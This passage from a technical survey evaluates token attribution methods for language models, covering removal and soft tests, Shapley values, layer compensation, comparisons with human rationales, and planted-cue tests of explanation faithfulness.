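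A large change can also be misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a text with missing parts can trigger unrelated behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. It also criticises removal tests for assuming that each part of the input contributes independently.

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model, so a mask is an ordinary input for it. But this doesn't help test a ranking for an existing model that wasn't trained this way.

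Another remedy is to average over everything that could have stood in a word's place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score the token at position $i$ of a prompt $x$ by how much it raises the probability of the response $y$ above that average:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_t P(y \mid x_{i \to t})\, P(t \mid \text{the rest of } x)}$$

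The sum covers every token $t$ in the vocabulary, weighted by how well it fits the other words, so there is no need to choose a single replacement such as "puppy" or "baby". In the earlier example, the probability of "barking" was 0.30 with "dog", 0.27 with "puppy" and 0.001 with "baby". If these three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.231, and "dog" scores $\log(0.30/0.231) = 0.26$.

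A full calculation for GPT-2 would take about 50,000 runs per position, one for each token in its vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on only seven prompts and on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well the score works more generally.

### Methods that keep more text look better

Researchers have also tried to make the tests less abrupt. Soft tests keep each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1, and replace it with zeros otherwise. The removal version keeps each embedding with probability $1 - s_i$ instead. If $d$ is the distance between the output distribution and the original one, the two scores are

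$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ d_{\text{zero}} - d_{\text{keep}})}{d_{\text{zero}}} \qquad\quad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $d_{\text{zero}}$ is the distance when all the embeddings are zero. Soft-NS is the counterpart of sufficiency and Soft-NC of comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan noticed that these scores depend on how large a method's scores are on average, since the expected number of words kept is simply the sum of the $s_i$. They measured this on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines attention and gradients:

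| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Random scores came second on Soft-NS, ahead of every established method in the comparison, because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods.

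The correction raises all of a method's scores to some power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04 would keep 1.3 of four words on average. If the target is to keep half the words, $\alpha = 0.5$ changes the scores to 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which keep two words on average. The ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeated the tests for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the area under the curve.

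Random scores fell to last place on the corrected Soft-NS for the film reviews. Grad-ELLM, which had come first on those reviews before the correction, came seventh of nine methods when averaged over five datasets, with both Llama and Mistral. It still led on the corrected Soft-NC, but in one of the two models the lead was 0.520 to 0.517. A lead that small could come from tuning, because the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines was chosen separately for each model and dataset, using the same measures that were then reported. Methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text.

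Earlier results with the uncorrected scores are therefore hard to interpret. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues added the two uncorrected scores together to compare Noiser with nine other methods. On factual prompts, Noiser averaged 1.81 and the next best method 0.59, on a logarithmic scale where random scores get 0. Part of that gap may be due to differences in how much text each method kept.

A test that removes the same number of words for every ranking avoids this problem. Ordinary comprehensiveness at a fixed number of words is probably safer for a list made by patching, or for a rank sum that has no natural scale between 0 and 1.

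### Hiding a password in a long text

Removal tests have no known correct answer to compare a ranking with, but researchers can create one by building a prompt in which only a few words could matter. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in long, unrelated passages and asked for the password. They then measured the hit ratio, the share of a method's total score that goes to the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question.

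Their own method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), gives every input token $i$ an adjustable bias $\alpha_i$, which changes how strongly all attention heads attend to that token. It searches for the biases that minimise

$$-\log p(\text{answer} \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. The second term penalises large biases, so that only tokens that help the answer keep one. The biases are the scores.

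These are the hit ratios for Mistral 7B. The columns headed "contrast" are calculated from them and compare the average score of a relevant token with that of a distractor:

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Contrast | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 1 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 13.6% | 2.0 | 1.8% | 2.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 2.4 | 3.7% | 5.3 |
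| AT2 (a linear model) | 20.4% | 3.3 | 5.6% | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 10.7 | 15.4% | 25 |

Hit ratios fall on long texts because far more distractors share the total, but the contrast column shows that the average relevant token stands out more than in shorter texts. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods collapse on long texts. Even a perfect ranking can have a low hit ratio. If each of the 72 relevant tokens scored ten times as much as each of the 9,928 distractors, all 72 would rank at the top, but the hit ratio would be only 720/10,648, or 6.8%.

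The pruning test is better evidence about rankings because it depends only on the order of the tokens. It removes the lowest-ranked tokens from long prompts and measures how often Qwen3 14B still answers multiple-choice questions correctly. With half of the tokens removed, the model answered 81.7% of questions correctly using ABO's ranking and 81.2% using AT2's. With 95% removed, it answered 51.2% correctly using ABO's ranking, 36.2% using AT2's, and 9.8% using input times gradient.

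A large bias in ABO shows that more attention to a token would help the answer, not necessarily that the model relied on that token. In one mathematics problem, the word "remaining" had too little influence in the original run, and the model got the answer wrong. Increasing the attention on that word led to the right answer.

### When the evidence is spread over many words

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings on text where the answer is in one place, such as a password, and on text where it is usually spread out, such as the sentiment of a film review. The method takes the direction that represents the answer token and passes it backwards through a linear approximation of the network. Each input token's score measures how closely its embedding matches the direction that arrives at its position.

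They call their tests disruption and recovery. Disruption replaces the embeddings of the top tokens with zeros, and recovery replaces all the others. Both measure the probability of the right answer that is left, so a good ranking has low disruption and high recovery. These are the areas under the curves for Llama 3.1 8B, with disruption first:

| Ranking | Facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
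|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |
| Last-layer attention | 5.3 / 24.8 | 22.0 / 82.0 | 79.7 / 91.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.9 / 24.5 | 17.9 / 79.5 | 81.3 / 92.4 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |

Layer-wise Target Propagation had the highest recovery throughout, but its lead in disruption was clearest on film reviews. The other methods shown did little better there than removing words at random, presumably because the remaining words still reveal whether the reviewer liked the film.

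Jantsch and colleagues didn't include activation patching in this comparison of word rankings. They compared it with their own method only on attention heads, where the two methods shared 14 of their top 20. They expect their method to do worse when parts of the network interact strongly, because a linear approximation leaves those interactions out.

### Words that share a clue and words that need each other

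Scoring one word at a time has the same weakness. In the invented cases below, two words carry the same clue, like "awful" and "terrible" in a review, or matter only together, like "Nobel" and "Peace" before "Prize". The probabilities are those of the model's answer when it receives neither word, just one of them, or both:

| | Same clue | Only together |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.10 | 0.10 |
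| Either word alone | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Both words | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Necessity score of each word | 0 | 0.80 |
| Sufficiency score of each word | 0.80 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A necessity ranking puts two words at the bottom when they give the same clue, as in the earlier review. When the words have an effect only together, each gets credit for the full 0.80, so the scores add up to twice the total effect. Testing sets of words reveals the first mistake, because removing both words together lowers the probability by 0.80.

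One can also measure the interaction directly:

$$\text{interaction} = p(\text{both}) - p(\text{first only}) - p(\text{second only}) + p(\text{neither})$$

It is −0.80 for the shared clue, +0.80 for the words that need each other, and zero when two effects simply add up.

### Shapley values and their cost

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the words. Imagine adding the words to the text in a random order and recording how much the probability changes when a given word arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all orders:

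$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[p(S \cup \{i\}) - p(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $S$ is the set of words already in the text. With a shared clue, a word adds 0.80 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. For two words, the Shapley value is always the mean of the necessity and sufficiency scores.

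This fixes the zeros and the double counting, but it makes the two cases look identical. A value of 0.40 doesn't show whether removing "awful" would change the label. The separate necessity and sufficiency scores show both that and the type of interaction.

No list of individual scores can describe such a model completely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores imply and the actual change. In the shared clue example, removing the first word, the second, or both gives actual drops of 0, 0 and 0.80. Shapley values imply drops of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.80, so if the three removals are equally likely, their infidelity is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3 = 0.107, compared with 0.213 for the necessity scores. The best possible scores, 0.267 for each word, still have an infidelity of 0.071.

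Those best scores depend entirely on the changes included in the test. If the test only removed one word at a time, the necessity scores would be perfect, so infidelity can be as circular as a deletion test.

Exact Shapley values also take far too many runs for most texts. A 25-word tweet has $2^{25}$ subsets of words, about 34 million, and each needs its own run, whereas a necessity ranking takes 25 patched runs. In practice, researchers sample random orders of the words instead. A hundred orders would take about 2,500 runs and leave a standard error of 0.04 on each word in the shared-clue example, which is too large to separate words with similar scores.

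Yeo and colleagues object to SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, because most of the word subsets it uses are unnatural texts. The same objection applies here. The formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so about half of a word's value comes from texts in which at least half of the other words are missing. Replacing the missing words with words from a second text avoids the gaps but can produce nonsense, since most mixtures of two sentences aren't sentences.

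### Later layers can make up for a removed part

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much later layers make up for a removed layer in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they first calculated how much one layer directly added to the logit of the predicted token. They then replaced that layer's output at the last position with the same layer's output from other prompts.

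When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers restored about 70% of what it had directly added to the logit. For example, removing an attention layer that directly added 2.0 would lower the final logit by only about 0.6. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top prediction's logit and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a small effect as proof that a part is unimportant.

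Unlike removing a layer, replacing a word at layer 0 leaves no copy of it anywhere, so the model can recover only if the other words or what it learned in training supply the same information. After a patch at layer 6, copies may remain at other positions. A near-zero score at layer 0 is therefore stronger evidence that a word has little influence than a near-zero score in the middle layers.

Neighbouring layers also adjust to each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the two layers' additions was about −0.2. When the researchers doubled the earlier layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something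 similar, though they caution that this may be a separate repair mechanism.

Much of the early evidence on activation patching comes from GPT-2, which didn't show this pattern. In the other models, patching a single layer's output could understate that layer's importance, because the next layer adjusts to the change. Patching the whole hidden state should reduce the problem, because the layer's output and everything it was added to then come from the same run.

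## Do the top-ranked words match what people judge important?

Removal tests compare a ranking with the model's behaviour, whereas comparing it with the words people would pick tests its plausibility. No study seems to have compared word rankings from activation patching with people's choices. Tian and colleagues came closest, but they compared tweets with journalists' choices and checked the words only by eye. The evidence about words comes from other methods, which use gradients or attention, or remove or replace words. Replacement is the most relevant to patching, because swapping one word for another gives the same score as patching that word at layer 0.

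### How researchers collect human judgments

Most researchers ask annotators which words justify a label. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had crowd workers label about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, as hateful, offensive or normal. If at least two of a post's three workers found it hateful or offensive, two or three of them highlighted the words that justified this label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post in the dataset has 23. They highlighted nothing in normal posts.

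The annotation instructions affect which words people mark. In one dataset in *ERASER*, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For a contradiction they had to highlight words in both sentences, but for "neither" they could highlight words only in the second. A ranking that puts a word from the first sentence at the top of a "neither" pair therefore scores lower, even if the model relied on that word.

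Researchers also have to merge the marks of several people. Suppose one annotator marks only "dull", a second marks "dull" and "lifeless", and a third marks "dull" and "film". *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps a word if at least half of the annotators marked it, which would leave only "dull". Keeping every word that anyone marked would leave all three words. Mathew and colleagues average the marks, so "dull" would count three times as much as "film" before a final rescaling.

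A survey can rank words more directly. Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, showed prompts such as "Let's think step-by-step" to 15 people and asked them to choose up to three words that mattered most for solving a task. A word's score is how often people chose it.

Researchers can also show people finished explanations and ask for their opinion. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked users how faithful different explanations seemed. Users preferred some methods that had looked similar to the others in automated tests. Such ratings still measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

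Some researchers use a language model in place of people. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, had GPT-4.1 rank up to 20 words per text and treated its lists as the correct answers. *Learning to Explain* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark words in the training texts of two datasets. According to its main text, two independent annotators marked the test texts, but according to its appendix, they checked marks that a language model had already made. Annotators will probably agree more if they start from the same suggestions than if they start from unmarked text.

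People usually mark the words that justify the correct label, which *ER-Test* (2022) describes as the standard procedure. If a classifier wrongly labels a negative review positive, the marked words support the negative label, so a faithful ranking need not match them. *Learning to Explain* avoids this problem by testing only texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

### Scoring the agreement

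Take the invented review from earlier, "The plot is awful, the acting is terrible and the ending is slow". An annotator marks "awful", "terrible" and "slow", while a method's ranking starts with "awful", "plot", "terrible", "ending", "slow". The method's top three words and the annotator's three have two words in common and four different words between them, so

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.50 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{2}{3} \qquad \text{token F1} = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3}} = 0.67$$

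Precision is the share of the method's words that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the method found. The overlap is also called intersection over union or the Jaccard index. For a single text, F1 equals $2 \times \text{overlap} / (1 + \text{overlap})$, so ranking methods by F1 or by overlap gives the same order.

These numbers mean little without a chance level. Three words picked at random from the 13 in this review would have an average F1 of 3/13, or 0.23. If the annotator had marked nine words and nine were picked at random, the average F1 would be 0.69.

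Both measures also require a cut-off, here the top three, but average precision doesn't. It averages the precision at the rank of each marked word, which is 1/1 for "awful", 2/3 for "terrible" and 3/5 for "slow", giving 0.76. *ERASER* uses a closely related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

If people's answers form a ranking too, one can calculate a rank correlation. Suppose a survey puts the words in the order "awful", "terrible", "slow", "plot", and the method puts them in the order "awful", "plot", "terrible", "slow". The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the Spearman correlation is

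$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(0 + 1 + 1 + 4)}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 0.40$$

Joshi and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which can compare lists that contain different words. With $A_d$ as the share of words that the two lists have in common in their top $d$, it is

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} A_d + p^{\,k} A_k$$

They set $p$ to 0.95, so the last term for the top ten words has a weight of $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60. The score therefore depends much more on which words are in the top ten than on their order.

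### How far people agree with each other

Annotators often disagree about which words matter. *ERASER* reports F1 scores between annotators from 0.62 for questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.87 for fact-checking. The fact-checking annotators marked whole sentences, which are easier to agree on than single words.

Some of these figures are also too high because, for three of the six datasets, the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. The film reviews had two annotators, with a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.80. If a majority of two means both, the vote contains only the words that both marked, so each annotator's recall is automatically close to 1. Precision is then the share of one annotator's words that the other also marked. Comparing the two annotators directly would therefore give an F1 of about 0.69.

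In the survey by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, the average overlap between two people was 0.47. This is well above chance for the longer prompts, since two people who each picked three words at random from a ten-word prompt would have an average overlap of 0.20. But the researchers counted "step-by-step" as one word, so "Let's think step-by-step" has only three words, and two people who each picked two of them at random would have an average overlap of 0.56.

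Joshi and colleagues had two annotators rank the words of 100 texts from each dataset by importance. Agreement, measured by rank-biased overlap, was 0.61 to 0.72 between the annotators and 0.54 to 0.70 between people and GPT-4.1. On hateful posts, it was 0.62 between the annotators and 0.54 between people and GPT-4.1, so a model's labels are a worse substitute for people's there than on product reviews.

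For hate speech, *Learning to Explain* reports an agreement of 0.46 between the people who marked words. The number comes from Mathew and colleagues, who seem to have measured agreement on the labels (hateful, offensive or normal) rather than on the words.

If two people's marks have an F1 of 0.69 with each other, a method that scores 0.69 against one person's marks agrees with that person as well as the other person does. A method can score somewhat higher against merged marks, because merging removes some individual quirks, but a score near 1 would be suspicious on most of these datasets.

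### Most methods score far below that limit

*Learning to Explain* compared twelve existing methods with human marks, using BERT classifiers. These are the token F1 scores for some of them, along with a new method called ExpNet:

| Method | What it uses | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | nothing | 0.258 | 0.293 |
| LIME | word removal | 0.347 | 0.290 |
| SHAP | word removal | 0.330 | 0.276 |
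| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.287 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM | gradients at the last layer | 0.234 | 0.396 |
| Last-layer attention | attention | 0.327 | 0.362 |
| ExpNet | attention and human marks | 0.398 | 0.473 |

Grad-CAM was the best existing method on hate speech but did worse than random choice on film reviews. The two word-removal methods did the opposite. So a method's agreement with people on one dataset is a poor predictor of its agreement on another.

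On a third dataset, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, all twelve methods scored between 0.32 and 0.36, below the 0.387 for random choice. The researchers took the top 15 tokens from every sentence, which probably explains the low scores. Most sentences in that dataset have fewer than 15 tokens, so every method would have selected nearly the whole sentence, regardless of its ranking.

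ExpNet is a small neural network that takes BERT's attention weights as input. It was trained to find the words that people had marked, then tested on tasks that were not used in training. It had the highest agreement with people on all three datasets. Nothing in its training rewarded finding the words that the classifier relied on, so agreement with people can improve without any improvement in faithfulness.

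### Which words of a prompt matter?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues compared their survey with scores based on replacing and removing words. For each word in a prompt, they made about nine altered prompts by deleting the word or replacing it with a synonym or related word. A word's score is the percentage of altered prompts that change the model's answer, averaged over 150 questions per dataset. If "breath" has two replacements and one changes the answer to a question, the score for "breath" on that question is 50.

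They tested seven prompts on GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all now old models. With GPT-4o mini and the prompt "Let's think step-by-step", the highest-scoring word was "step-by-step" on two sets of mathematics problems and "think" on a set of reasoning questions. People also considered "step-by-step" very important and "Let's" much less so. The word scores for the two OpenAI models matched people's judgments more closely than those for Llama and Mixtral.

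The comparison with human judgments is weak evidence. The paper presents it in charts without reporting a correlation. Three words can be ordered in only six ways, so a random ranking would match the human one a sixth of the time.

People's choices and the score also measured different things. People chose words they thought would help solve the task, while the score counts any change in the answer, for better or worse. In one test, deleting "step-by-step" from "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" made GPT-4o mini more accurate.

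Chance may account for much of the scores on hard problems. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran the models with some randomness, so an uncertain model could change its answer even if the prompt stayed the same. On algebra problems, where GPT-4o mini was right 68% of the time, the top three words in one 16-word prompt, "answer", "sure" and "right", scored 27.7, 27.6 and 26.4. On the reasoning questions, where it was right 97% of the time, the top scores were below 5. The researchers conclude that prompts matter more for hard tasks. They tested whether each word's effect was significant by comparing it with repeated runs of the original prompt, but they didn't subtract the variation between those runs from the scores.

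### Hate speech: agreement and effect can diverge

If the words that people mark were also the words that classifiers rely on, the methods that agree best with people should also cause the largest drop in the prediction when their top words are removed. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, measured both. They used the English posts from *HateXplain* and a set of posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. These are the results for each method's top words:

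| Method | English: token F1 | English: drop | Hinglish: token F1 | Hinglish: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (word removal) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Input times gradient | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

On the English posts, attention rankings matched human judgments best, but removing the words ranked highest by Integrated Gradients had the largest effect on the model. On the Hinglish posts, LIME rankings matched human judgments best, but removing the words ranked highest by input times gradient had the largest effect.

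This isn't a clean comparison of methods, though, because each row describes a different classifier. Qureshi and colleagues wanted to teach classifiers to use the words that people had marked, so they added a penalty to the training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \times D_{KL}(\text{human marks} \,\|\, \text{method's scores})$$

The attention row comes from a classifier trained with a penalty that pushed its attention weights towards the human marks, so the high agreement partly reflects how well that training worked. Qureshi and colleagues don't report agreement for the classifier trained without the penalty. LIME was also limited to fewer than ten words per post, which may have reduced its effect, while the other methods could select up to 25.

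The agreement scores are slightly puzzling. On English posts, the attention row has an overlap of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.58. For a single post, an overlap of 0.33 corresponds to an F1 of 0.50, and averaging over posts can only lower that F1. The mismatch suggests that the paper averaged the two measures in different ways.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar mismatch with three decoders that they had fine-tuned as classifiers. Their method looks for the main patterns in how hidden states change from token to token, and ranks tokens by how strongly they contribute to these patterns. It uses neither gradients nor word removal. They compared it with Integrated Gradients and with principal component analysis (PCA), another way of finding patterns in the hidden states. On hateful posts they got these results, with GPT-4.1's lists in place of human marks:

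| Model | Measure | Joshi and colleagues' method | Integrated Gradients | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Share of GPT-4.1's words in the top ten | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Drop in accuracy (%) | 45.5 | 50.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Share of GPT-4.1's words in the top ten | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | Drop in accuracy (%) | 44.3 | 57.0 | 47.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Share of GPT-4.1's words in the top ten | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
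| Mistral 7B | Drop in accuracy (%) | 44.5 | 34.8 | 51.2 |

In Llama and Qwen, the method that found the most of GPT-4.1's words affected accuracy least. In Mistral, PCA was best on both measures. Joshi and colleagues write that their method consistently came first or second in the masking test, but it came last of the three on accuracy in four of nine comparisons.

Agreeing with people's judgments therefore doesn't always conflict with finding the words that affect the model. But the methods differed only slightly in how well they agreed with people, and those differences didn't reliably predict which method had found the words that mattered to the model.

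### When an irrelevant word changes the answer

Some words that no person would mark as important can have a very large effect. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.2 on questions from CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about probabilities and causes. They asked each question 100 times, then removed one token at a time and asked each altered question another 100 times.

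GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong nearly every time after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered another question, which differed mainly in its variable names, correctly only 8% of the time, and removing any of several tokens raised this to almost 100%.

Removing information that a person would need for a formal solution can also have little effect on a model's accuracy. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions, or the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the questions lacked some or all of the necessary probabilities, the models' accuracy was 11 to 21 points above chance.

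The researchers conclude that the models rely on superficial patterns in the questions, which the models may have learned from copies of CLadder's questions in their training data. The results are good evidence that the words a person needs can differ from the words that affect the model. However, the researchers decided which tokens were irrelevant without surveying anyone, though few people would disagree about "hard".

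The meaning of the effect of "hard" is less clear. A score of 8% over 100 runs shows that GPT-5.2's answers varied, so the logit difference probably changed a lot. If the model had always given the more probable answer, a tiny change near the boundary could have reversed it. Going from a probability of 0.99 to 0.01 requires the logit difference to change by about 9.2.

The finding may also depend on whether the model uses extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 got 74.9% of this type of question right without extended reasoning and 99.1% with it. The token tests seem to have used the version without it, since the model got one question right only 8% of the time. A model that works through the calculation might depend much less on a word like "hard".

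Removing a token isn't quite the same as patching it at layer 0 either, because it shifts every later token by one position. Replacing "hard" with another word would show whether the answer depended on that word or on the unusual text left by removing it.

### Do later layers agree better with people?

Tian and colleagues merged rankings from the embedding layer and the first six transformer layers. An older study, *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023), seems to support using later layers, since it concluded that they give explanations that make more sense to people. Hou and Castanon used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to score the hidden states of a 12-layer RoBERTa model one layer at a time.

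Because a middle-layer score may not belong to the word at its position, Hou and Castanon used RoBERTa's masked-word predictor to translate each hidden state into words. They then gave each state's score to the input words it most resembled. Patching has no such step, so their result doesn't directly apply to a ranking made by patching.

They also never compared their rankings with words people had marked as important. For each label, they listed the words with the highest total scores across the dataset, giving more weight to rare words, and counted the words that appeared in two labels' lists. The lists from their best layers shared far fewer words than those from the other methods. They take this as a sign of better explanations, because a word that indicates a positive review shouldn't also indicate a negative one.

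That is reasonable for "excellent" but not for "not", which can decide the label of both "not good" and "not bad". A faithful method could score poorly on this test because it correctly ranks negation words highly.

Hou and Castanon's removal tests are more relevant to the choice of layers. On film reviews, layers 5 to 8 did best. In one test, they hid the least important words first. A good ranking should make average accuracy fall slowly in this test, but they scored a fast fall as good, so the results are hard to interpret. When they revealed the most important words first, average accuracy was 0.867 with layer 7, 0.797 with layer 0 and 0.748 with a random order. The layer-0 scores came from ordinary Grad-CAM without the translation step, so the layer alone may not explain the difference. On news articles, layers 6, 8 and 9 did best, but SHAP did slightly better than all of them.

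These are middle layers, and Tian and colleagues also used two of them, 5 and 6. In the study of biology papers, a middle layer also matched an expert's trigger words best, again with a gradient method. *AdapLeR* (2022), which describes a way to speed up models by dropping tokens as they pass through the layers, compared token scores from each layer with human rationales. It found that gradient scores agreed with people better than the alternatives, but this result compares methods, not layers. So there is some reason to expect gradient methods at middle layers to agree best with people, but there is no direct evidence for patching.

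### Sensible evidence or striking words?

If a ranking matches people's judgments, the model may be using sensible evidence. *Learning to Explain* considers this agreement a more principled test than removing words, at least where people have to act on the explanation, because removal produces unnatural texts and models can make up for missing words. Removal tests do have these weaknesses, but agreement with people still doesn't measure what the model relied on.

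A method can also agree with people because it favours striking content words, regardless of how the model uses them. In *HateXplain*, the three most common content words in the highlighted parts of hateful posts appear in 30% of all hateful posts, and the equivalent three for offensive posts appear in 47% of those. A fixed list of six words would find some of the words people highlighted in many posts, without access to the classifier.

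*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) lists the most common words in a collection of texts about forced labour. In one group of annotations, five of the eight words that people marked most often ("work", "workers", "labour", "said" and "children") were also among the eight most common words in the collection. A method that favoured the topic's common words would have matched many of these marks.

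This suggests two easy checks. The first is to use a fixed word list as a baseline. *ER-Test* describes human rationales made from such a list, in which every word on the list counts as important in every text. If a method agrees with people no better than the list does, there is no evidence that its agreement depends on the model. The second is to train another classifier on randomly shuffled labels and rank its input words. If that ranking agrees with people just as well as the original did, the agreement comes from the method.

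Disagreement is equally ambiguous, because the method may have missed words that the model relied on, or the model may have relied on words that people wouldn't choose. Human marks can also be incomplete. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested human marks as if a method had produced them, by keeping or removing the marked words. In one text, the model had to judge whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator had marked the release date but not the title, and the model lost almost all confidence in its answer when it was given only the marked words. In another, the annotator had marked only one of two insults, so removing it changed almost nothing.

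Removing the words people marked lowered the probability of RoBERTa's prediction by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, so people tend to mark words that matter to a good classifier. But on five of six datasets, keeping only the marked words preserved RoBERTa's predictions less well than it preserved those of simpler, less accurate models. Carton and colleagues therefore warn that a method can match human marks more closely without scoring well on tests of faithfulness.

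They also found labels for which the comparison hardly makes sense. People who look for personal attacks in a comment mark no words if there aren't any attacks. A classifier may also label an empty text "no attack", so an empty set of words appears to be a perfect explanation. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the score for an empty text.

### Planting a misleading cue

To find out whether a disagreement comes from the method or the model, researchers can train a classifier to rely on words that no person would mark. For the invented classifier that relied on "Read more", they would add that phrase to 95% of the negative reviews in the training data and 5% of the positive ones. They would train a second classifier, the control, on the same reviews with "Read more" added to half of each group, so that the phrase carries no information about the label.

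The researchers next check that the cue works. Suppose adding "Read more" to new positive reviews makes the first classifier label 80% of them negative but changes only 1% of the control's labels. The researchers then know that these words strongly affect the first classifier and hardly affect the control. The human marks are the same for both classifiers, since people would mark "dull" and "lifeless" regardless of which one is tested.

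The rankings from the two classifiers can then separate the explanations:

| Top words with the planted cue | Top words in the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Read, more | dull, lifeless | The ranking follows the classifier |
| dull, lifeless | dull, lifeless | The method favours words that people find striking |
| Read, more | Read, more | The method favours something else, such as the end of the text |

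For the top two words, a faithful method's F1 against the human marks would be 1 for the control and 0 for the classifier with the planted cue, and this drop in agreement would be correct. A method with an F1 of 1 for both would look better in an ordinary comparison with people, but it would have missed the words that can make the classifier with the planted cue mislabel 80% of positive reviews.

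For a simpler test, Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 20 prompts, such as "Say the word green", in which one word determines the correct output. Their method ranked that word first in 90% of the prompts, compared with 60% for LIME. But a person would also pick "green", so the test can't distinguish a method that finds the words that influence the model from one that matches human expectations.

The position of the cue should vary, because late layers can give high scores to the end of a text regardless of its words. Its strength should also vary, because a classifier may rely almost exclusively on a perfectly reliable cue, while accidental patterns in real data are usually weaker and mixed with good evidence. Adding "Read more" to 70% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones would be a harder and more realistic test.

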